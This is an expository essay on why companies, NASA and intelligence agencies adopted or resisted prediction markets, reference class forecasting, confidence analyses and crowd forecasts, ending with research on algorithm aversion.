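From the late 1990s, some companies tried to forecast things that can't be formally verified, such as how many cars they would sell the next month or whether a product would be ready by November. They used prediction markets, in which employees bet on the outcome and the price gives a probability. These forecasts were often better than those of the companies' own specialists, yet most companies dropped the markets after a trial. Some governments went further and made probability estimates compulsory for large engineering projects.

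### Hewlett-Packard's sales forecasts

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and the California Institute of Technology began a joint project to improve the company's sales forecasts. The reasoning was that many employees know a little about future sales, such as what one big client is planning, but meetings are a poor way to collect this knowledge, and quotas and budgets give people reasons to hide it (Chen and Plott 2002, *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*).

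Chen and Plott divided the possible sales of a product into about ten ranges and created a share for each. When the sales figure was known, a share in the correct range paid $1 and the others paid nothing. If a share in the range from 1,001 to 1,100 units sells for 30 cents, the traders put the chance of sales in that range at about 30%.

The organisers picked employees from different parts of the business and gave them shares and cash, because managers did not want staff to lose their own money. Each market ran for a week and was open at lunchtime and in the evenings to avoid distracting people from their work. Most of the markets forecast sales three months ahead.

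Hewlett-Packard made 12 forecasts this way in three years. Chen told BusinessWeek (2006) that the markets were more accurate than the official forecasts in six cases out of eight. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method no better than the official one would do at least this well about 14% of the time by chance. The official forecasters may also have used the market results, as Chen and Plott heard had happened more than once, which would have made the official forecasts harder to beat. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a related betting method was more accurate than the official sales forecast 59% of the time in a later trial at Intel.

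### Microsoft's project deadlines

Deadline forecasts are more likely than sales forecasts to embarrass people. In August 2004 a manager in Microsoft's testing organisation approached Todd Proebsting, a researcher there who had given a talk on prediction markets. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) reports that the manager had spent months helping to create software for Microsoft's own programmers, which was due in November. Proebsting told a reporter for Time's *The End Of Management?* that executives could ask, "What does the market know that we don't know?" if a prediction market forecast a delay.

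*Prediction Markets*, a report by the trading firm Keyrock, describes a Microsoft contract, probably for the same project, that would pay out if the work finished on time. Its price fell almost to zero within minutes, which suggests that the staff already knew the schedule could not be met and that the news had not reached the people in charge. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) cites a similar case from the 1990s, a trial at Siemens in which the market predicted that a software project would certainly miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested that it could still meet it.

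By 2006 Microsoft had run 15 to 20 prediction markets. Berg (2007), in *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, lists forecasts of schedules and bug counts, and describes a new version in which employees bet by moving a slider. The economist Robin Hanson was struck by how little interest there was in the results. Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, called the schedule forecasts a "big win" and asked why people resisted them. One possible answer was that software managers gain from promising early dates, which their bosses take as a sign of ability, and accurate forecasts would remove that advantage. Hanson also listed more ordinary explanations, including that the extra accuracy was not worth the time.

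Managers at the electronics retailer Best Buy used a discouraging forecast from a prediction market. In the autumn of 2006, the price of a contract on whether the company's first store in China would open on time fell from $80 to between $40 and $50. The store opened in January 2007, a month late. Jeffrey Severts, the vice president in charge of the markets, said the warning had helped prevent a longer delay (Lohr, 2008, *Betting to Improve the Odds*).

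### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest company markets:

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Whether the company would meet its goals for the quarter | Weekly vehicle sales, and focus groups' interest in new features | Commodity prices, economic data and elections |
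| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Ford is the best test because it already had experts who forecast weekly sales. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than theirs, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. The trial covered only six types of vehicle for 13 weeks, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

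Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with the markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the ranges that in-house experts had set for the markets, since the experts had tried to make each range equally likely. The markets were more accurate there too, but the experts may have put less effort into setting ranges than they would have put into a real forecast. Cowgill had helped create Google's market, and Zitzewitz had worked briefly for both Google and Ford.

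Traders at Google were too optimistic about the company's goals and overreacted to news. Ford's traders were too optimistic about new features. When employees were divided over a feature, it almost never won enough support in the focus groups. At Google and in Ford's sales markets, the errors disappeared over time, as experienced traders bet against them and less skilled traders dropped out.

Google's data also show that people who worked on a project, or had friends who did, made about 10% of the trades and were biased towards betting on success. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. A common worry about such markets is that project members will push up the price to impress their managers. Some may have tried, but enough knowledgeable colleagues were trading to correct them.

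The forecasts sometimes influenced decisions. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its market. That market tended to overrate features, so a low price for one was good evidence that customers would not want it.

At a company meeting, a senior Google executive discussed the company's goal of hiring someone to lead a new project, which it had missed for six quarters in a row. Google's prediction market had correctly predicted the failures. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," the executive joked, before announcing changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter. Google told its teams to set goals they would meet only about 65% of the time, which helped because a forecast of failure was not necessarily a criticism of the team.

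### Why most companies stopped

Lohr reported that dozens of large corporations were testing prediction markets in 2008. The head of one firm that sold the software said that the markets would "really change the way companies are run". Yagudin and colleagues, who wrote their 2021 report for the lending company Upstart, found that most companies had used prediction markets only for a short time. Google's first market, Prophit, ended after its main advocates left. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the academic collaboration did, although Lohr describes a later market in its purchasing department that forecast the price of memory chips.

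The law was an obstacle, but probably not the main one. US regulators and state gambling laws restrict real-money betting, and in 2008 a group of economists, including four Nobel laureates, asked for an exemption for small research markets. Companies avoided the problem by using play money and prizes. Ford could not offer prizes to employees outside the United States, but it still got useful forecasts. Legal limits therefore do not explain why companies gave up markets that were running legally.

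Embarrassment better explains resistance to markets on internal deadlines. Yagudin and colleagues summarise Hanson's view that such markets remove excuses and expose hypocrisy, and compare them to a colleague who is right but bad at office politics. Hanson's explanation fits Microsoft's lack of interest in its successful schedule forecasts, but not the Google executive who joked about the market's harsh forecast at a company-wide meeting and announced changes to the plan, or the managers at Best Buy.

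Yagudin and colleagues give more weight to cost. A forecast has value only if it changes a decision, and they list several reasons why this seldom happened:

- Good questions are hard to write. They must concern something that managers are unsure about and employees know about, and the outcome must be clear.
- A company has few employees with any skill at forecasting, whereas a public market can draw on the whole world.
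- Better data analysis has improved ordinary forecasts since the early trials.
- Managers may not notice a modest improvement in their decisions.

The prizes were cheap compared with employees' time. If 200 Google employees each spent an hour a week on the market, at a cost of $100 an hour, their time would cost $260,000 over a 13-week quarter, or 26 times as much as the prizes. A market would have to improve some fairly large decisions to earn that back.

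Yagudin and colleagues also argue that if the markets were very useful, employees who changed jobs would have spread the news. This argument is strong against large benefits but weaker against moderate ones. They admit that they are much more confident that companies do not adopt the markets than they are about why.

The evidence from Koch fits both explanations. Its traders forecast events outside the company, which embarrassed nobody, and 57 of the 58 people invited took part. The market had been running for more than five years when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote about it. But Koch's profits also depended heavily on commodity prices, so accurate forecasts were worth more to it than to most firms. Yagudin and colleagues advised against internal markets in general but made a possible exception for economic questions of this kind. Employees usually know less than outsiders about the economy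 but more about their own projects, so companies could learn the most from staff on questions such as whether a project was late, which managers were least keen to ask.

Some companies ran markets that did not check bets against real outcomes. In 2007, InterContinental Hotels ran a market to rank its technology staff's ideas and gave prizes to the players whose bets best matched the opinion of the others. Ford later ran markets on new features in which the payout depended on the final market price. Traders in such markets can win by guessing what their colleagues will say, even if those colleagues are all wrong.

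### Company markets by 2026

After the report for Upstart, Yagudin and colleagues added a note that Google had started a new internal market called Gleangen. Public markets have grown much faster than internal ones. Since the 2024 US election, Kalshi and Polymarket have made betting on news events familiar to millions of people, and a manager can now look up the odds of an election result or an interest-rate cut without asking employees to trade.

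Public prediction markets have removed part of the case for internal ones, because they cover outside events, which companies found easiest to ask about. Public prices help little with a company's own deadlines, because its employees are the ones who know the answer and the information is often confidential. There is little evidence that companies have returned to internal markets, and most published results still come from trials that began before 2010.

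### Reference class forecasting

Planners of large projects have the same difficulty with optimistic deadlines and budgets. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who collected data on hundreds of transport projects, found that costs usually exceeded the estimates and that the errors had not shrunk over the decades. Flyvbjerg concluded that planners should spend less effort on the details of their own project and look at how similar ones had turned out. The idea came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The method, called reference class forecasting, has three steps:

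1. Choose a group of similar projects that are already finished.
2. Work out how far their costs exceeded the estimates.
3. Raise the new estimate by enough to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated such corrections for Britain's Department for Transport. Half of the rail projects in their group had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. One of the first uses was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its basic estimate was about £255 million, and the planners had added a quarter for unexpected costs, which brought the total to about £320 million. The correction gave higher figures:

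- For a 50% chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- For an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

Edinburgh's line opened in 2014, on a changed route, and cost £776 million. One bad result does not discredit the method, because the 80% figure allowed for one project in five to cost more. But it shows that the correction is a minimum precaution and cannot guarantee that a project stays within its estimate.

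The result also depends on the choice of group. The equivalent figure for roads was 32%, so if the analysts had grouped a tram running along streets with roads, the 80% budget would have been only £337 million. Planners who know that their budget includes a generous correction may also spend the extra money. Still, anyone who objects to the choice of group has to propose a better one, and others can then inspect the reasoning.

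Since 2003, Britain's Treasury has told government departments to adjust their estimates for optimism, and the Department for Transport adopted Flyvbjerg's figures in 2004. Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland have since introduced versions of the method.

### NASA's 70% rule

NASA uses each project's own plan to calculate its odds of meeting its budget and schedule. In the 1960s it used PERT, the scheduling method made famous by the Polaris missile, but dropped it in 1967 after concluding that the gain in accuracy did not justify the cost, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015). Between 2000 and 2009, 17 of its 20 projects over $250 million exceeded their budgets, and costs grew by 53% on average.

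Since 2009 NASA has required such projects to calculate a joint confidence level, the probability of meeting both the budget and the deadline, before they start building. The team lists every remaining task with a range of costs and durations, along with the things that could go wrong and their probabilities. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, choosing random values from the ranges. If 700 of every 1,000 simulated projects cost no more than $500 million and are ready by June 2030, the joint confidence level for that budget and deadline is 70%.

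NASA promises Congress a cost and schedule that the project has an estimated 70% chance of meeting, but may give the project manager only enough money for a 50% chance. Senior officials keep the difference and can move it to another project if the first does not need it.

Ten projects with a confidence analysis had launched by August 2015. Five had stayed within or very close to their budgets, and only two had overrun by more than 10%. This was far better than the record before 2009. But three of the ten had calculated their confidence levels only after an earlier budget had failed, which made the new one easier to meet. The 70% confidence level implies that at least seven in ten projects should stay within budget. If the calculations were right, five or fewer would do so about 15% of the time, so the estimates may still have been somewhat optimistic.

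The improvement may have come from larger budgets more than from better estimates. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared the project teams' own estimates at an early design review with the final costs. Development costs rose by 28.0% on average in missions with a confidence analysis and by 27.5% in those without one. Schedules slipped by about the same amount in both groups. The samples were too small for the test to detect an improvement of less than about 20 percentage points.

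Prince, who managed the cost office at NASA's Marshall centre, also looked at 13 missions for which NASA's science directorate had its own figures. Costs grew by an average of 4.5% over the budget that NASA had promised, and by 20.4% over the teams' earlier estimates. The engineers apparently remained optimistic, and the rule helped by making senior officials promise more realistic totals.

The analysis is only as good as the information that teams enter. The Inspector General's staff examined nine projects closely and found serious weaknesses in five:

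- OCO-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide, was to replace one lost when its Taurus XL rocket failed. The team planned to use the same type of rocket and left the risk of another failure out of its analysis. When a Taurus XL failed again in 2011, on a different mission, OCO-2 had to change rockets, and its cost rose from $350 million to $468 million.
- The team building LADEE, a lunar probe, had trouble getting a full list of risks because people were too confident about their own parts of the work. An outside estimate added $27 million and eight months.
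- The reviewers of ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice, gave its team data on past overruns at similar projects. The team chose not to rely on them. NASA later raised the project's budget from about $860 million to $1.1 billion.

The ICESat-2 reviewers offered information that could be used in a reference class forecast. Flyvbjerg's method can also guard against omissions like those at OCO-2, because the costs of past projects include problems their planners did not foresee.

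Several teams used the analysis to justify an estimate they had already made. The Inspector General recommended that the software keep a record of changes to the inputs, so that reviewers could see whether a team had adjusted them to get an acceptable answer. NASA accepted the other seven recommendations but not this one.

Large projects are still the main problem. Cost growth across NASA's major projects reached about 31% in 2020, worsening for the third year in a row, according to *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO also noted that projects were reluctant to update their estimates as new risks appeared. By then, NASA had tightened the rule to make projects costing over $1 billion repeat the analysis at several stages.

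GAO reported in 2025 that 30 of the 53 major NASA projects that had finished development or come close to it since 2009 had kept their overruns below 15%. GAO's *NASA* (2026) put the total overrun of the 18 projects then in development at nearly $4.7 billion, almost three-quarters of it from the Orion crew capsule. Orion had a confidence analysis in 2015, the same year the Inspector General warned that the 70% confidence level might not suit programmes consisting of one huge project, which cannot draw on savings from other projects.

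### What project managers think

The Inspector General found that some people at NASA saw the confidence analysis as a way to improve management, while others saw it as one more task before they could start building. Some teams said it took several months of work. MAVEN, a Mars probe, cost 17% less than its budget, but its managers credited good management and a stable team rather than the analysis. Supporters said the process made cost estimators, schedulers and risk managers talk to each other, which is useful even if the final percentage is wrong.

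Dillon, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process*, asked ten project managers at NASA's Goddard centre to rate 13 sources of information about risk from 1 to 5 for usefulness in their own projects. Comparisons of alternative designs scored highest, averaging 4.3, followed by technical reviews by colleagues at 4.2. Probabilistic risk assessment came last at 2.7. On a manager's own project, a review by colleagues can find a problem that somebody can fix that week. Ten managers are too few to represent NASA.

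Dillon and colleagues suggest that managers may come to dislike formal risk processes when an unlikely disaster strikes that the analysis missed, when the analysis takes so long that it delays other work, or when it lists so many risks that the important ones get lost. These are reasonable complaints about badly run analyses, and a manager who has seen no other kind has little reason to expect better.

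Construction firms have more freedom to ignore such methods. Senesi, Javernick-Will and Molenaar interviewed and surveyed people in engineering and construction to find out why probabilistic risk analysis was still uncommon there, although it had been available for decades. They recommend that managers train their staff, set up procedures for managing risk and regularly tell everyone involved in a project about the results.

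That advice would help firms that want to use the method but do not know how. It would do less to address competition for contracts. A builder who adds 57% to a bid to allow for likely overruns will probably lose to one who does not, and the builder who leaves out the allowance may be able to charge for the extra work later anyway. Clients who pay for overruns have more reason to want the calculation, which may be why governments have been the ones to require it.

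## Crowd forecasts in US intelligence, 2010 to 2026

While many companies were giving up their prediction markets, the US intelligence agencies opened one. They also paid for a public tournament to find the most accurate way to forecast world events. Both programmes produced good forecasts, but analysts hardly ever used them in their reports.

In an earlier attempt in 2003, the Pentagon's research agency planned a market in geopolitical events but shut it down after an outcry about people betting on national security, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). The intelligence agencies got their own research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), in 2006. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* links its creation to the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

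### The classified prediction market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Users traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, though only several hundred took part regularly.

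Researchers compared the market with the agencies' written reports by turning 99 forecasts from 41 reports into market questions. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcome and the reports' were 42 points away.

The five readers had also given their own forecasts, and a critic who reanalysed the data found these about as accurate as the market's. The reports may therefore have scored badly partly because their wording was hard to turn into numbers. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers had answered, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. A policymaker would have had the same difficulty interpreting the reports.

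### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament ran from 2010 to 2015. IARPA chose five university and industry teams to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. It recruited thousands of members of the public and relied mainly on prediction polls, in which people enter a probability directly instead of trading in a market.

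Samotin and colleagues attribute its success to three techniques:

1. **Training.** Forecasters learned to recognise common biases and to start from base rates. If the question was whether a ruler would lose power this year, they would first find out how often rulers in similar positions do.
2. **Teams.** Forecasters did better in groups than alone.
3. **Extra weight for the best forecasters.** Each year the project named its top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. It gave more weight to people with good records when it combined everyone's forecasts.

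The superforecasters became more accurate after their selection. If they had only been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, and teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%.

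### How far the project beat the analysts

In November 2013 a *Washington Post* column reported that the tournament's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper from the company that grew out of the project, repeated the claim and put the margin at over 30%.

Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later admitted that its website had been imprecise and gave a more careful account. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, but it combined forecasts from ordinary participants and superforecasters. Nobody had compared superforecasters directly with analysts. If the 34.7% refers to Brier scores, a market average of 0.20 would correspond to about 0.13 for the project, and the project's typical error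 would be about a fifth smaller than the market's.

The correction followed a research consultancy's review. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the project's own prediction market had done about as well as the classified one, and that a simple average of its forecasters' predictions had done notably worse. Much of the project's advantage therefore seems to have come from how it combined the forecasts.

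After weighting the forecasts, the winning method pushed the result closer to 0 or 100%. The usual reason is that each person knows only part of the evidence, which makes the average too cautious. Suppose the weighted forecast is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The Brier score for that question improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not. The adjustment therefore helps only if the crowd is too cautious.

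The researchers picked this method after seeing the results, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is, although they said several others came within 2% of it. The comparison is good evidence that the agencies should have used polls instead of a market, but weak evidence that members of the public have better judgement than analysts. Analysts also chose which questions to answer on the classified market, and may often have chosen ones outside their speciality.

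### Why analysts did not cite the forecasts

One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the classified prediction market while it operated. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use prediction polls in a finished report, though the project's training material circulated among analysts.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former officials between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why. Their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers compared the answers with five hypotheses drawn from earlier studies of technology, risk and bureaucracy:

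| Hypothesis | Share of interviewees | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers do not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the forecasts' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
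| Opacity | 8% | People distrust a method they cannot follow |

One interviewee pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, which threatened the hierarchy. Another thought middle managers would fear a record of their mistakes. A former analyst had not known the forecasts had any value and had assumed the market's users were bored colleagues without a real job.

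The study has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts in forecasting and academia, and all the interviewees already knew about the programmes. Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. The top three explanations came from 15, 14 and 12 people, so their order means little.

The main question also asked how to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programmes. That wording invites answers about sponsors and offices, so the answers probably understate opacity as an obstacle. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but Samotin and colleagues discuss this under the theme of lack of interest. When they asked what information should accompany a forecast, most answers were about the method.

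### Why no office took over the market

IARPA develops new methods and expects other agencies to run them. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took charge of the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and colleagues found that no agency was responsible for introducing analytic tools across the whole intelligence community, and one interviewee said that when everyone shares a responsibility, no one takes it on.

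In 2021 Ciocca and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon's research agency and IARPA had started about a dozen forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018, and that nearly all of them had ended during the Trump years. Some had run their course, and others had lost support inside the agencies.

Many interviewees thought a senior champion could solve the problem by asking to see crowd forecasts in important reports. This would give analysts a reason to use the forecasts, but the effect might not last. The Defense Intelligence Agency's use of percentages had powerful supporters in 1976 and faded after they left.

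A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them would be harder to abandon. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of interviewees supported such a rule. Some of the others expected analysts to treat it as a formality, as some NASA teams had treated their compulsory confidence analysis.

### The analysts' case

*The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), by a CIA analyst, argues that analysts are better at describing adversaries than at predicting outcomes. Policymakers want to know why a problem exists, how it could develop, what signs to watch for and how a foreign government would react to each of their options. If new sanctions are unlikely to work because the target's leaders have found ways around the old ones, a policymaker needs that explanation to think of something better, and a forecast of a 15% chance of success doesn't include it.

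Tournament questions can also be too narrow. A report might warn that a country is at risk of widespread violence. To make this scorable, the organisers might ask whether two named groups will fight before 1 January and cause at least 100 deaths within a week. The answer could be no even in a year of widespread violence. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought that forecasting platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

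The comparison between the market and the reports gives this view some support. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. These readers seem to have learned something from a report's explanation even when they rejected its conclusion, though readers' forecasts did not improve significantly overall.

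Another objection concerns US standards, which require analysts to state how confident they are in the evidence behind a judgement. The Lowy Institute points out that a market price cannot convey that confidence, because nobody knows why each trader bought or sold. This objection is weaker against polls, because their organisers can ask forecasters for their reasons.

These are good arguments for keeping written analysis, but they do not justify leaving its forecasts unscored. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the agencies do not systematically check their estimates, and that many officials call such checks impossible or unwise. Bobby W., a CIA analyst who disagrees with those officials, wants accuracy to count in training and promotion, and calls it a failure of duty to fill forecasts with words that nobody can check.

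The agencies have moved some way towards using numbers. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence set official probability ranges for words such as "likely", much as Sherman Kent had proposed in 1964. But an analyst can still use "likely" for any probability from 55% to 80%.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. By April 2021 it had more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries. Forecasters are anonymous volunteers who compete for a place in an accuracy ranking. Unlike the US market, the platform uses polls, is unclassified and is open to allies.

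Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. By November 2021 it had collected 19,000 forecasts, which they call "amazing results" in terms of use across government. But the US market had attracted three times as many people and ten times as many forecasts over a longer period, so participation was not its problem. Cosmic Bazaar should be judged by whether ministers and analysts use its forecasts, which the participation figures do not show.

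### The later US pilots and AI models

In autumn 2021 a senior US intelligence official announced that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. The first of three planned platforms, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022. The University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran it with the company Cultivate Labs, and its first questions covered technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Platforms for civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were due later that year. Officials and experts interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues gave an average 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd platform within five to ten years.

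Nearly three years after the launch, supporters of crowd forecasting were still asking the government to adopt it. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) urged the incoming administration to "resume" work on it. They wrote that efforts to bring forecasting training and probabilities into intelligence analysis had "fallen flat", largely because of internal politics. They also accepted part of the analysts' case, writing that the IARPA tournaments had favoured questions that were easy to write and score over ones that mattered for policy. They proposed that the officials who would use the forecasts help write the questions.

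AI models could save analysts time by answering hundreds of forecasting questions and revising the answers every day. But only two of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed named difficulty of use as an obstacle. Saving time would not give analysts a professional reason to cite the forecasts or create an office to run the system. Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the crowd platforms.

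Cheap forecasts could still address one of the analysts' objections, because officials could ask for a separate probability for each policy option. Those probabilities would be harder to check. If a model gives sanctions a 20% chance of success and negotiations a 50% chance, and the government negotiates, there will be no outcome to check the 20% against.

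## Five explanations of resistance and what they predict

The crowd forecasts were accurate and intelligence analysts still ignored them, so accuracy alone does not win practitioners over. The histories, and research on how people adopt new methods, suggest five explanations for resistance:

1. The method was immature, or its champions oversold it.
2. It fitted badly with practitioners' daily work.
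3. It threatened their judgement and status.
4. It exposed them to blame.
5. No decision depended on its results.

The explanations imply different remedies. If practitioners resist a method because it is immature, their resistance should fade as the method improves, but improving it won't help if they resist because no decision depends on it.

### The earlier cases compared

The last column counts roughly from the first serious use of a method to the point where organisations expected ordinary practitioners to use it.

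| Method | Champion | Practitioners | Main objection | Was it right? | What changed | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of reactors | Atomic Energy Commission, then NRC staff | Reactor engineers and regulators | Missing scenarios and poor data | Yes about totals, less so about rankings | Three Mile Island, then savings for owners | 23 |
| Risk assessment at NASA | Outside review panels | Shuttle engineers and managers | Too few records, too costly | Partly, but NASA's own odds were worse | Two Shuttle accidents | About 50 |
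| Schedule probabilities | Polaris office, later NASA headquarters | Engineers and project managers | Little help with technical work | Mostly | Cost overruns led NASA to require them | About 50 |
| Proof of software | Academic computer scientists | Programmers | Too much effort, changing specifications | Yes for most software | Easier tools, recently AI-written proofs | Not routine after 59 |
| Proof of chip arithmetic | Intel and AMD | Chip designers | No prominent dispute | – | The Pentium bug | 14 |
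| TLA+ at Amazon | Chris Newcombe | Software engineers | Works only on tiny problems | No | It found a serious database bug | 4, in some teams |
| Probabilities in intelligence reports | Sherman Kent | Intelligence analysts | False precision | Partly | Official ranges for words in 2015 | Percentages not routine after 62 |
| Company prediction markets | Researchers and enthusiastic managers | Managers and staff forecasters | Not worth the time | Probably, for most firms | Little | Most firms stopped |
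| Crowd forecasts in intelligence | IARPA | Intelligence analysts | A probability does not help decision makers | Partly | Little | Not routine after 16 |

The main objection was at least partly right in seven of the nine cases, but this did not determine how the method fared. Critics of reactor risk assessment had some of the best arguments, and the method still became routine. Adoption was quickest in the chip arithmetic and TLA+ cases, where the companies paid for their own errors.

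### Immature and oversold methods

The method's immaturity explains much of the early opposition to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Stephen Hanauer worried about missing scenarios and thin data, and the Lewis panel largely confirmed these doubts. Regulators relied on PRA more once analysts had better data and better ways to handle common-cause failures.

Overselling did damage of its own. The Reactor Safety Study lost much of its credibility because of its reassuring summary, and the VIPER advertisements turned supporters of formal verification into critics of the chip. Practitioners are right to distrust very low probability estimates. Apostolakis writes that experienced risk analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

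But improving a method is not always necessary or sufficient for people to adopt it. Facebook's programmers at first ignored Infer's warnings and later fixed more than 70% of them, although the analysis had not changed. The Good Judgment Project made crowd forecasts more accurate, but analysts still did not cite them.

Apostolakis also complains that critics expect PRA to produce the right number at once, which gives an industry no time to learn the method. This was a fair defence of NASA's early studies. But advocates of a method can always ask for more time, so the defence is convincing only if they also say when the numbers should start to match experience.

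### Poor fit with daily work

In 2002 Cynthia Riemenschneider, Bill Hardgrave and Fred Davis published a study of 128 software developers at a large American company. The company had let them work as they liked and was introducing a methodology, a standard set of steps for developing software. According to the University of Arkansas' *Resistance Is Futile*, the developers trained for six weeks and then received written instructions to start using the methodology. Six weeks later, the researchers asked whether they intended to use it.

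Whether developers intended to use the methodology depended most on whether they found it useful. Its complexity, its compatibility with their existing practices, pressure from other people and the company's order to use it also mattered. Hardgrave said that "positive consequences for the organization cannot offset negative consequences for the individual" and pointed out that a methodology can help a company in the long run without making individual developers more productive in the short run. Developers who are paid for individual output then have little reason to adopt it.

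The researchers measured intentions at one company, and some developers may have given the answer their managers wanted. Still, the result fits what happened at Amazon, where engineers adopted TLA+ because it found bugs in their own designs. It also fits the long resistance to software proofs, which took programmers a lot of effort and mostly benefited other people.

Poor fit explains much less about forecasting, because few of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed mentioned difficulty of use.

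### Threats to judgement and status

Psychologists have tested whether people reject a method because it would replace human judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. Participants predicted how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to a person's forecasts, usually their own, or to a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen the model's forecasts and the actual results.

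People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the students and 90% to 97% larger on the airline rankings. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. Of the 741 participants in one group who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not have the same effect.

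Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds. The researchers told some that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards 163 pounds when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, but only 30% of the way when they thought it came from other participants.

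The two sets of results are compatible, because the participants in the second set had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the first set, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. People seem to start with some trust in a formula and lose it quickly when they see errors. This puts PRA and scored forecasts at a disadvantage, because they leave a record of their mistakes and unwritten judgement does not.

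People are also particularly attached to their own judgement. In a study of 403 people by Logg and colleagues, 88% preferred a model's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

Professionals were less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public to make three forecasts, with advice from a public forecasting tournament. The professionals gave the advice little weight, whether it was attributed to people or to an algorithm. They were less accurate than the public when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. Three questions are too few to measure the loss of accuracy well, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. But the professionals discounted both kinds of advice, which suggests that confidence in their own judgement mattered more than dislike of machines.

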